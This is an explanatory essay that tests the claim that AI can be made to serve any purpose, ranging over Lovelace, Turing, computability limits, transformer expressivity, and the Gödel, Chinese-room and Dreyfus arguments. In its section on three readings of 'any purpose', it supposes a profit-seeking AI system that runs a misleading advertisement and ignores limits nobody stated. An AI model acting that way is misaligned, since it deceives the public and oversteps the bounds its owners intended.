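# Is AI limited to any one form of intelligence, and can it be made to serve any purpose?

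## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do what people do by thinking, such as understanding a sentence, proving a theorem, planning a journey or recognising a face. Researchers long built a separate program for each job. The best-known systems today are general-purpose. *International AI safety report 2025* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes such systems as able to do many different tasks, from translation to making pictures.

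The breadth of AI systems has made an old argument common again. Roughly, the argument is that AI copies human intelligence only in some respects, it is not bound to the human pattern, and engineers can code it for any purpose, so nothing keeps it below human ability. This argument contains several separate claims, which are easier to tell apart when listed as steps.

- Step 1: a computer can run any exact procedure.
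- Step 2: such a procedure, run with resources that exist, can do whatever intelligence does.
- Step 3: nothing ties the procedure to the human pattern.

Few people dispute Step 1, which rests on the mathematics of computation. Step 2 is a much stronger claim. Philosophers who think no procedure can fully capture human understanding will reject it, as will engineers who think the right procedure exists but would need more time or memory than anyone could ever supply. Step 3 matters because present systems learn largely from human writing. Someone could accept that machines can in principle do everything people do and still suspect that a machine that learns from people won't get much beyond human ability.

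Even with all three steps in place, the conclusion is only that nothing keeps AI below human ability. It doesn't follow that AI will reach that level, just as most adults will never learn Finnish even though nothing prevents them.

### Three readings of "any purpose"

The phrase "any purpose" is also ambiguous, since it can mean any computable function, any task people want done, or any goal a system might pursue.

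Sorting a list is a function because each input list has exactly one correct output. A short procedure can compute it by comparing each item with its neighbour, swapping the two if they are in the wrong order, and going through the list again until a full pass makes no swaps. A programmer can prove that this works for every finite list. The mathematics behind the claim that a computer can do anything is about functions like this one, and it covers only computable functions, meaning those that some exact step-by-step procedure can work out and finish.

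Diagnosing a disease is a task that takes in symptoms, scans and a medical history and produces the name of an illness, but no formula connects them. Two diseases can produce the same symptoms, so a procedure that uses only the symptoms cannot always be right, and doctors themselves disagree. Success is therefore a matter of degree, and the only way to measure it is to compare the system's answers with what the patients later turned out to have. How well a computer can do the task depends on medicine and data as much as on computers.

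Maximising a company's profit is a goal because the instruction describes a result and leaves the means open. A system that pursued it would choose its own steps over weeks or months, such as cutting prices, reducing staff or perhaps running a misleading advertisement. Instilling a goal reliably is a different problem from getting a task done, because it depends on what the system is really aiming for and whether it would keep to limits that nobody thought to state.

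Evidence for one reading of the claim does not carry over to the next. The universality of computers does not show that AI can diagnose cancer, and success at diagnosing cancer does not show that a machine will reliably adopt whatever goals its owner has.

### Lovelace, Turing and the Dartmouth proposal

The dispute is older than the electronic computer. Charles Babbage, a Cambridge mathematician, designed a mechanical computer called the Analytical Engine but never completed it. He lectured on it in Turin in 1840, and the engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account of the lectures in French in 1842. Ada Lovelace published an English translation of that account in 1843 and added a long commentary, *Notes by the Translator*. She wrote there that the engine had "no pretensions" to originate anything, and her next sentence is often quoted in the debate: "It can do whatever we know how to order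 it to perform."

Lovelace made the remark to guard against exaggerated hopes, though later writers often treat it as a verdict on how little machines can do. Elsewhere in the notes she made large claims for the engine's range. Babbage's earlier Difference Engine could only add, so it could tabulate only one family of formulas. The Analytical Engine took its instructions from punched cards, like those of the Jacquard loom, and with the right cards it could work out any function. She thought it might even compose music, if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in a form its operations could handle. She also observed that the engine could reach results nobody had worked out before, provided people knew the series of operations.

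Her limit therefore applies to the method. If no one knows how to do something step by step, no one can order the engine to do it.

Alan Turing (1950) gave several replies to Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. One rests on universality, the property that lets one digital computer mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. If some machine of this kind can originate something, then the Analytical Engine, which was universal, could have mimicked it and originated the same thing, given enough storage and speed. The reply is sound but conditional, since it does not show that any machine can originate anything.

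Turing also replied that machines often surprised him. He thought that people who deny this wrongly assume that whoever knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it, a mistake he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians. Chess is a counterexample, because anyone can learn the rules in an afternoon but nobody knows whether White can force a win.

Turing's most far-reaching answer was about learning. He wrote roughly a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might write a program able to hold its own in conversation, if none of their work had to be discarded. As a quicker way, he suggested programming something like a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. Reward signals would make the behaviour that led up to them more likely, and punishment signals would make it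 less likely. The machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". If so, nobody needs to know how to order the behaviour that results, and the limit in Lovelace's remark no longer applies to it.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He had taught his child machine only a few things, and he considered the method too unorthodox for the experiment to be a real success.

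The same paper contains an early version of Step 3. In Turing's test of machine intelligence, the imitation game, a machine tries to pass for a human being in typed conversation. He raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Such a machine could think well and still lose the game. He called the objection very strong, and answered only that it would not matter for a machine that did pass.

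Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, sought support for a two-month study by ten researchers. The proposal was apparently the first text to use the phrase "artificial intelligence", according to the Computer History Museum's *The 1956 Dartmouth Workshop and its Immediate Consequences*. They proposed to work from what they called a conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it.

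McCarthy and colleagues had already made much of the three-step argument. They took it as given that if any machine can do a job, a programmer can make a computer simulate that machine. They suspected that the computers of 1955 were too slow and had too little memory for many of the brain's higher functions, but thought the major obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of those computers. They also saw why Step 2 needs its clause about resources. If a machine can check answers mechanically, it can solve a problem by trying every possible answer in order. They set this method aside as inefficient and asked for a theory of how large a calculation has to be.

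Lovelace's remark and the Dartmouth conjecture both assume that someone must describe an ability before a machine can have it. The Dartmouth agenda also included another approach, networks of artificial neurons, which had already produced partial results. Present AI descends mainly from that approach, and its builders work much more as Turing suggested than as the conjecture implies.

### Why "coded" is the wrong word

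Coding a machine for a purpose ordinarily means writing down what it should do. A programmer who wants a chess program might write a rule that counts a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine, then chooses the move that leaves the best balance of points after the opponent's best reply. Anyone who can read the program can see why it took a knight, and can change how much a knight counts by changing one number.

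A trained chess network contains no such line. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds the results, and passes the total through a simple fixed function to the units in the next layer. A chess network takes in the position as numbers and outputs a score for each legal move. Its weights start out random, so its first moves are poor. The network then plays games against itself, and after each batch a training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the moves that led to wins more likely.

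The programmer has written the rules of chess, the layout of the network, the procedure for adjusting the weights, and the objective, which is to win. The code doesn't include a rule that a knight is worth three pawns. If the network plays as though it were, people discover this by testing it.

A program of this kind, whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set in training, is what researchers mean by a model. The shifting of the weights follows a short formula. The programmer defines a loss, L, a number that is large when the output is bad. For each weight w the training program works out how steeply L would rise if w rose a little, and then moves w a small step the other way:

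w (new) = w (old) − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the steepness and η is the size of the step. Training repeats this for every weight, over an enormous number of examples. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes AI as something people grow more than design. He calls it, to a first approximation, the product of one straightforward optimisation step repeated on a huge amount of computing power. He adds that OpenAI's large training runs are in effect experiments, and that their results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

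### How a large language model is made

A large language model is a very big neural network that learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a text. Its developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

Pretraining is the first and largest phase. The model works through a very large body of data and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. If the text reads "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token is already in the text. The next line of a physics derivation is hard to predict without some grasp of physics, and this is the usual explanation of why such a simple objective produces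 such varied abilities.

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, until it answers a question instead of adding more questions.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. The score may come from people, from another model that judges the answer, or from an automatic check, such as whether software passes its tests. Turing observed that a pupil who learns only from rewards and punishments receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. He concluded that the teacher also needs another way to communicate with the pupil. Pretraining fills this role for a language model, giving it language and a great deal of knowledge before reinforcement learning begins.

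How much each phase contributes is in dispute. In a post OpenAI published in November 2026, its chief scientist wrote that the techniques of modern AI mostly draw on the results of one general process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, although from a distance they may look like older software, with each technique aimed at a particular capability. In his view, prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring out abilities the model already has in latent form. His evidence is the history of OpenAI's own models. As their predictions improved, as measured by perplexity, they went from writing coherent paragraphs to learning from a few examples, then to fluent conversation, and lately to new results in mathematics. It was not clear beforehand when each ability would appear. He calls this picture simplified and grants that step-by-step reasoning, which made the models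 far more capable, does not show up in perplexity at all.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that concession covers a great deal. On OpenAI's own figures, pretraining scores barely moved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. The company's progress over that period must therefore have come almost entirely from post-training, which is everything that follows pretraining, and from the move to models that reason at length before they answer. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 likewise found that improvements increasingly come from post-training.

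The disagreement matters for whether AI can be made to serve "any purpose". If a system's abilities come mostly from pretraining, it gains a broad range of them more or less together. If they come mostly from post-training, its strengths depend more on which tasks its developers chose to reward. On either account, people trained the abilities into the system rather than programming them by hand.

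Lovelace's remark is still true of such a system's learning procedure, which the computer carries out exactly as programmers ordered, but not of the resulting behaviour, which nobody knew how to order. The popular claim also needs correcting, because engineers cannot simply code a model for a purpose. They have to find examples of what they want or a way to score it. This is easy for chess or a program with tests, but much harder for sound judgement or good advice. Pachocki acknowledges that current algorithms generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify.

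## What a universal computer can and cannot do

Step 1, the claim that a computer can run any exact procedure, goes back to *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936), which Turing wrote fourteen years before he proposed educating a child machine. "Computer" was then the name of a job. Many thousands of people in business, government and research calculated by hand according to fixed rules, and Turing broke their work down into steps simple enough for a machine. "Entscheidungsproblem" is German for "decision problem". Logicians were looking for a mechanical method of telling whether any given formula of logic is provable. To prove that no such method exists, Turing first had to define "mechanical method" exactly.

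### Turing machines and the universal machine

A Turing machine has a tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite list, and a head that scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table lists whether to write or erase a symbol, whether to move one square left or right, and which state comes next. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, leaving an empty square after each digit for rough notes.

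| State | Action on a blank square | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | Move right | 3 |
| 3 | Print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | Move right | 1 |

Turing argued that machines of this kind can do any calculation that a person can do by rule. A person can tell only finitely many symbols apart and take in only a few squares of paper at once. (Nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.) Turing also assumed that a calculation involves only finitely many states of mind. To answer the objection that a state of mind is richer than the setting of a machine, he imagined a person who gets up from the desk after every step and forgets everything. Before leaving, she writes a note with enough instructions to take one more step and write the next note. The notes and the symbols on the paper then determine the whole calculation,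 so it can be described without referring to her state of mind.

A machine's table is a finite piece of text, so it can also serve as input to a machine. Turing showed how to turn any table into a whole number, and the table above becomes a 47-digit number beginning 313325. He then designed a machine that can imitate every other. Its tape starts with the coded table of some machine M. The universal machine writes out M's situation, which consists of the symbols on M's tape, the position of M's head and M's state. It finds the matching entry in the coded table, writes out the resulting situation, prints any digit M would have printed, and starts again.

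Electronic computers follow the same plan, with instructions and data in one memory. They need only a new program, not new hardware, to do a new job. A neural network's weights, together with the arithmetic for applying them, are also a program in Turing's sense, so a universal machine can do whatever the network does, though more slowly.

### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

In *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland gives four conditions for what logicians call an effective method. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions. If followed without error, it produces the result in a finite number of steps. A person could carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil, and doing so takes no insight or ingenuity. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute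 every function whose values a person can obtain by an effective method. The logician Alonzo Church independently arrived at an equivalent claim and published it a few months before Turing.

Most logicians think nobody can prove the thesis, because "effective method" is an informal idea, although the philosopher Saul Kripke has argued that a proof is possible. The evidence for the thesis is strong. Church defined his functions by repeated substitution, without tapes or machines, yet Turing proved that their two definitions pick out exactly the same functions. Other definitions that logicians have tried since also pick out those functions. Kurt Gödel had called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", but Turing's analysis convinced him.

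The thesis is about people who calculate by rule, but people often use the same name for a much stronger claim, that a computer can simulate every physical process. The philosopher John Searle, for example, wrote that Church's thesis trivially implies that a computer can simulate the operations of the brain. Copeland objects that the arguments Church and Turing gave for their thesis do not support a claim about physical systems. Step 1 of the three-step argument alone does not establish that every physical process is computable. If it did, Step 2 would need only the premise that the brain is a physical system, plus enough time and memory.

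In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) stated as a principle of physics that a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could exist. Turing's machine cannot perfectly simulate the systems of classical physics, because their quantities vary continuously and a system has more possible states than there are finite inputs to describe them. Deutsch therefore designed a universal quantum computer and argued that it satisfies the principle. It can perform some tasks faster than Turing's machine but computes the same functions of whole numbers.

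Deutsch also pointed out that what machines can compute depends on physics as well as logic. Calculators exist because the laws of physics "happen to" allow devices that behave like addition and multiplication, and other laws might have allowed less, or more. Whether the actual laws allow more is still unknown. Copeland reports that even a version of the physical claim that requires only simulation to any chosen degree of accuracy is unsettled. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that the ordinary equation for waves in three dimensions can lead from computable starting conditions to behaviour that no Turing machine can reproduce, but nobody knows whether those starting conditions are physically possible. István Németi and his colleagues have described a computer that would use gravity's effect on time to compute functions beyond any Turing machine. These are reasons to treat the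 physical claim as a hypothesis, though a reasonable one, since no one has built a device that violates it.

### The halting problem

Some precisely stated questions cannot be answered by any program. In the best-known example, the halting problem, a program must determine whether any given program will finish or run forever. Strachey (1965), in *An impossible program*, called it folklore among programmers that no such program can be written. He had never seen a proof in print, though Turing had once given him one in a railway carriage. Turing's 1936 paper dealt with a slightly different question, whether a machine will keep printing digits forever. The logician Martin Davis formulated the halting problem itself in the early 1950s.

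A program that solved the halting problem would be very useful. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and no one has proved or refuted it. It is easy to write a program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. If we knew whether this program ever stops, we would know whether the conjecture is true. Running it isn't enough, because if it is still going after a year, it may stop the next day or never.

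Suppose somebody has written a program H that solves the problem. H takes the text of any program and an input for that program, always finishes, and correctly outputs "halts" or "loops". A programmer could use H inside another program, D, which takes the text of a program as its input. D first uses H to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "loops".

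D can be run on its own text. If H outputs "halts" for this case, D loops, and if H outputs "loops", D halts, so H is wrong either way. The same argument applies to any candidate for H, so no program can be right in every case.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it does not rule out an answer for any particular program. For many programs, such as simple sorting procedures, it is easy to prove that they finish. The theorem also does not prevent a machine from reasoning about the limits of machines. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) led a computer program to a proof of this theorem by suggesting definitions and intermediate steps, which the program checked.

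### Rice's theorem

The American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. His theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not of its text or running time. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. Turing had already proved something close to a special case, that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol.

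No checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever outputs the word "password", because such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Given any program P, one can write a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then prints "password". The new program prints the word if and only if P halts, so checking the new program would reveal whether P halts.

It follows that no general tool can determine, for every program, whether it will ever produce a given output. It may still be possible to verify a particular AI system, because engineers can design a program so that a proof is possible. A language model that accepts only a limited length of text also has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle someone could test them all. In practice there are far too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 different inputs of 1,000 tokens.

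### Why the same limits apply to people

Tamburrini (1998), in *Turing machines*, explains that, given Turing's thesis, logicians read uncomputability results as absolute limits on computing agents. A person who calculates by rule is such an agent. The proof above still works if we replace H with a committee of mathematicians who follow a rule book, because a program could follow the same book. People escape the limit only if they can do something that no procedure can reproduce. Some philosophers think Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that they can.

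People don't seem to have a general method for such questions. Goldbach's conjecture has been open for nearly three centuries. Turing thought it possible, so far as anyone then knew, that people could settle any given number of cases of his undecidable problem, though not by one uniform process. After enough cases, he thought, they would need an essentially new method. So the halting problem gives no reason to rank machines below people unless someone shows that people find these new methods in a way that no program could.

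### Computable but out of reach

Turing's machine has as much tape and time as it needs, but real computers have limited memory and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the truth-table test, which checks whether a formula of elementary logic is always true by trying every combination of true and false for its basic statements. Ten statements give 1,024 combinations. Each further statement doubles the number, so 300 statements give about 2 × 10^90, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when every method of solving it involves this kind of growth.

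Cleverer methods deal quickly with many large formulas. Whether a fast method exists for all of them is one form of the question whether P equals NP, which is still open. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists. Universality therefore doesn't guarantee speed, which is why Step 2 includes a clause about resources.

### Neural networks and universal approximation

Since present AI consists mostly of trained networks, its defenders often appeal to a different theorem, about networks in particular. George Cybenko proved in 1989 that a network with a single layer of units between input and output can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, if the layer has enough units. For a continuous function f and any margin of error ε, there are weights such that

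F(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

differs from f(x) by less than ε everywhere in the range. Here N is the number of units, the a, w and b are adjustable numbers, and σ is a fixed S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In 1991 Kurt Hornik showed that the S shape is not essential and that a wide class of other curves will do.

The case of one input shows why this works. A large w makes the S-shaped curve so steep that it is almost a step. An upward step followed by a downward step of the same height makes a block. Enough narrow blocks side by side, each as tall as f is at that point, trace the outline of f like the bars of a bar chart.

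The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a network that fits the examples will be correct between them. The number of blocks can grow astronomically with the number of inputs. Dividing the range of each of 100 inputs into only ten intervals takes 10^100 blocks. Placing the blocks also requires knowing f, whereas a training program has only some examples of f and adjusts the weights in small steps that may never reach the right ones.

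### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Most large language models use an architecture called the transformer. It turns each token of a text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines the information at each position with information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the model outputs one token, which completes one pass. A longer text adds parallel work within each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of sequential steps in a pass stays the same.

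Suppose someone has five cups in a row, A B C D E, and swaps two at a time. Swapping the first and second cups gives B A C D E. Swapping the second and fifth then gives B E C D A, and swapping the first and third gives C E B D A. The order of the swaps matters, so counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough to determine the final arrangement. The counts can be used only to tell whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which narrows the 120 possible arrangements to 60.

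A network can shorten the work by replacing each pair of swaps with a single rearrangement that has the same effect, then combining those rearrangements in pairs, and so on until one remains. This takes 7 rounds for 128 swaps and 20 rounds for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a long enough sequence still needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can perform.

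Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, state the general result, which they had proved in earlier work. They assume that the numbers inside the model have limited precision, enough to record a position in the text but not much more. In one pass, such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of components that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Tracking the cups lies outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Theorists doubt that the two are equal, but nobody has proved that they differ.

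### What changes when the model writes down its steps

A language model can write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, instead of answering in one pass. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass. In the cup problem, the model can write the arrangement after every swap, so each pass only has to handle the latest arrangement and one more swap.

How much this helps depends on how many steps the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal worked this out for an input of n tokens, assuming, as theorists believe, that several classes of problems are distinct.

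| Intermediate steps | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Perhaps slightly more, but it still cannot always tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
| About n | Simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, which covers the cups |
| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of n |

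Their proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each step. Each token records what the machine did, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer uses attention to look back to the last time the machine wrote on that square, so the text so far serves as the tape. The proof needs some idealisation, such as attention that is spread equally over selected positions and is zero elsewhere, whereas ordinary attention gives every position at least a little weight. Merrill and Sabharwal also concede that the number of passes in the last row of the table would probably be impractical with a large model. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports a related result by Li and colleagues that models of finite precision can use a chain of thought to solve step-by-step problems that would otherwise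 take proportionally more layers.

The restrictions disappear under stronger idealisations. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2021 that transformers whose internal numbers have unlimited precision are Turing-complete, meaning that they can compute whatever a Turing machine can. Ruizhong Qiu and colleagues proved in 2024 that a single transformer of fixed size can compute every computable function, given a suitable prompt for each one. The prompt serves the same purpose as the coded table on the tape of Turing's universal machine. However, Qiu's group chose the transformer's weights for the proof and set no limit on the number of steps it could write, so the theorem doesn't imply that a commercial chatbot could compute every computable function if given the right prompts.

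### How trained models do on the same problem

Recent experiments have compared these theorems with what training produces. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a close relative of the cup problem. Each input was a series of up to 128 rearrangements of five items, drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. The model had to give their combined effect. Using only these 60 removes even the small advantage that counting gives, so a shallow computation on long inputs should do no better than guessing, which succeeds 1 time in 60 (1.67%).

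Models that had learned to write the running result after each rearrangement were right every time, at every length. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models without written steps could follow only about the first 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. As the theory predicts, adding layers delayed the failure but did not prevent it. Models that wrote only some of the running results did no better than chance, although the theory allows a model to combine a few rearrangements in one pass.

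He and colleagues also found a clear case where weights that solve the problem exist but training doesn't find them. They used another set of 60 elements with a simpler rule of combination, for which a shallow circuit can in theory solve the problem perfectly. Models without written steps still got only a quarter of the answers right at length 128.

Larger models were much less reliable than the theory allows. He and colleagues described the problem in words to Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, asking for the final orientation of an object after a series of rotations. The prompt included a table with the effect of every rotation, so a patient person with paper could follow a series of any length. The largest model, with 32 billion weights and its full chain of thought, was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Beyond eight, no model exceeded 7.5%. These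 scores show that a transformer can have the capacity for a simple procedure and still fail to carry it out. They don't show what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do, because Qwen3 dates from 2025 and is well behind them.

Replacing the chain of thought with filler also lowered the scores of four openly available models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a standard set of competition mathematics problems. This evidence is weaker, because nobody knows how well a shallow computation could do on such problems, and because part of the loss may come from making the models answer after a page of filler, a situation unlike their training.

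A whole AI system can do more than a single pass allows, because it can write out its reasoning at length or write a program and run it on an ordinary computer. For example, it can track the cups with ten lines of code and no extra layers.

The mathematics supports only one of the three readings of "any purpose", namely "any computable function", and it assumes enough time and memory. No program can compute certain functions, such as the one that solves the halting problem. Others are intractable, which puts them beyond any computer that anyone could build. For the tasks people want done, a person or a training process still has to find a procedure that works.

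## Arguments that human intelligence is beyond any program

The search for a procedure that can do whatever intelligence does can succeed only if a feasible one exists, as step 2 claims. Philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists have disputed this claim for more than sixty years, but they do not all deny the same thing. Some think a machine could never behave as intelligently as a person. The philosopher John Searle accepted that one might and denied only that it would understand anything, so his objection does not rule out a machine that outperforms people. Others grant that a suitable program exists but argue that finding it would take more time or data than anyone will ever have.

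### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A formal system is a set of axioms with exact rules for deriving theorems from them, so a machine can check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent system F that can handle simple arithmetic, there is a formula G that amounts to "F does not prove this formula". If F proved G, F could also prove that this proof exists, which is the opposite of G, and F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G, so G is true.

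The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought this showed that minds are not machines. His argument in *Minds, machines and Gödel* (1961) was roughly as follows.

1. Any machine is a concrete version of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that it cannot produce as true.
3. People can see that this formula is true.
4. So no machine is a complete or adequate model of the mind.

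Adding the formula to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a new formula of the same kind.

Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets out a later variant by the physicist Roger Penrose. Suppose a formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel formula of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove this formula, although F′ was meant to include everything I could work out by assuming that I am F.

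Both versions are about behaviour. If they worked, a mathematician could write down and justify truths that a given machine could never output. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that it would then be impossible, even in principle, to build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people.

The weak premise is that people can see that the formula is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To get further than F, a person has to know that F is consistent, and for the argument to work, F has to be the system that captures all of her own mathematical reasoning. People have been wrong about the consistency of much smaller systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he regarded as laws of logic. In 1902, when the second volume of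 his work was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to show him that they led to a contradiction.

Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are slips, which people correct when they notice them. But a program can also make slips and correct them, and Gödel's theorem, which is about consistent systems, does not apply to such a program's full output, slips included. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) proves general theorems which imply that Lucas's own arithmetic would be inconsistent. Krajewski agrees with Gödel that the incompleteness theorems alone do not show that the mind is not a machine. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve.

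A recent theorem makes the hidden assumption explicit. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider an AI system A that examines a program and answers "well-behaved" (it always halts), "not well-behaved" or "don't know". They call A accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, and trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate. They then construct a program, here called Q, that takes as input a program P and a record of A's run on P. Q checks whether the record is genuine and ends in "well-behaved". If so, Q runs P on the same input that Q received and outputs something different from P's output. Otherwise, Q stops.

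If A is accurate, Q always halts, because Q only runs programs that A has correctly passed. But A can never pass Q. If it did, someone could give Q its own text and the record of A's run on it, and Q would have to output something different from its own output. So people who trust A can prove in a few lines that Q halts, even though an accurate A cannot give that answer.

Therefore, no system can be accurate, trusted and able to solve every problem that people can provably solve. People can solve a problem here that A cannot only because their proof assumes that A is accurate. A second program that took A's accuracy as an axiom could prove the same thing. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim to separate human reasoning from AI in general. Their main theorem does not cover systems that make occasional errors, as every mathematician does, but they prove a similar limit for systems that give well-calibrated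 probabilities.

Penrose concluded that the brain uses physical processes that no Turing machine can simulate. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that on this view thinking may still be computation in some wider sense. Nobody has found such a physical process, and Gödel's theorem gives no reason to expect one in the brain.

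### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle argues that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in Chinese characters on paper, and the man looks up their shapes and passes out the characters the rules specify. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from those of a native speaker, yet he has no idea what any of it means. A computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so it would not understand Chinese either.

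Searle later put the argument in more general terms. Programs consist only of rules for handling symbols by their shape, while minds have thoughts that are about something. Handling symbols this way is not enough to make them about anything, so running a program is not enough for having a mind.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, book and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors, and that he would then be the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese. But suppose someone asks him in English what the last Chinese story was about. He doesn't know, although he can write a correct answer when asked in Chinese. So his reports in English are poor evidence about whether anything in him understands Chinese.

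The robot reply is to connect the program to cameras and limbs, so that its symbol for "hamburger" has some link to actual hamburgers. Searle objected that the cameras only send in more symbols, which a man working inside the robot's head would understand no better. But a brain cell also receives only chemical and electrical signals, and no single cell understands English.

The story also relies on us picturing a man leafing through a book. Running a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. For a model with ten billion weights, a man doing one operation a second would need over 600 years to produce one token. We have little idea what to expect of a process on that scale, so our intuition about it deserves little confidence. This weakens Searle's argument but does not prove that the room understands, and philosophers still disagree about whether it does.

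We can compare programs with human ability without settling this dispute. Searle stipulates that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so his argument cannot set a limit on how good the answers are. If the room's rules were good enough to produce a correct treatment for a disease, the patient would recover whether or not anything in the room understood medicine. Searle also did not think that being a machine prevents understanding. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes his remark that our bodies and brains are machines. A critic may suspect that a system without understanding will eventually make mistakes that reveal the lack. That is reasonable to test, but it is a different argument from Searle's, which assumes that the room makes no such mistakes.

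### Dreyfus on skill and the body

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, criticized a narrower target in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the programs of his day, which mostly worked from facts and rules that programmers had written down. He argued that human skill does not consist of facts and rules. A learner driver may change gear at a set speed, but an experienced driver consults no rule, and if asked for one may give a rule she doesn't follow. Any written rule also needs further rules about when it applies, and those need others. People avoid this regress because they already have a sense of what matters in a situation. Dreyfus thought they have it because they have bodies, needs and a place in a shared way of life. A program made only of explicit facts and rules has none of these, so he concluded that it would never behave as people do.

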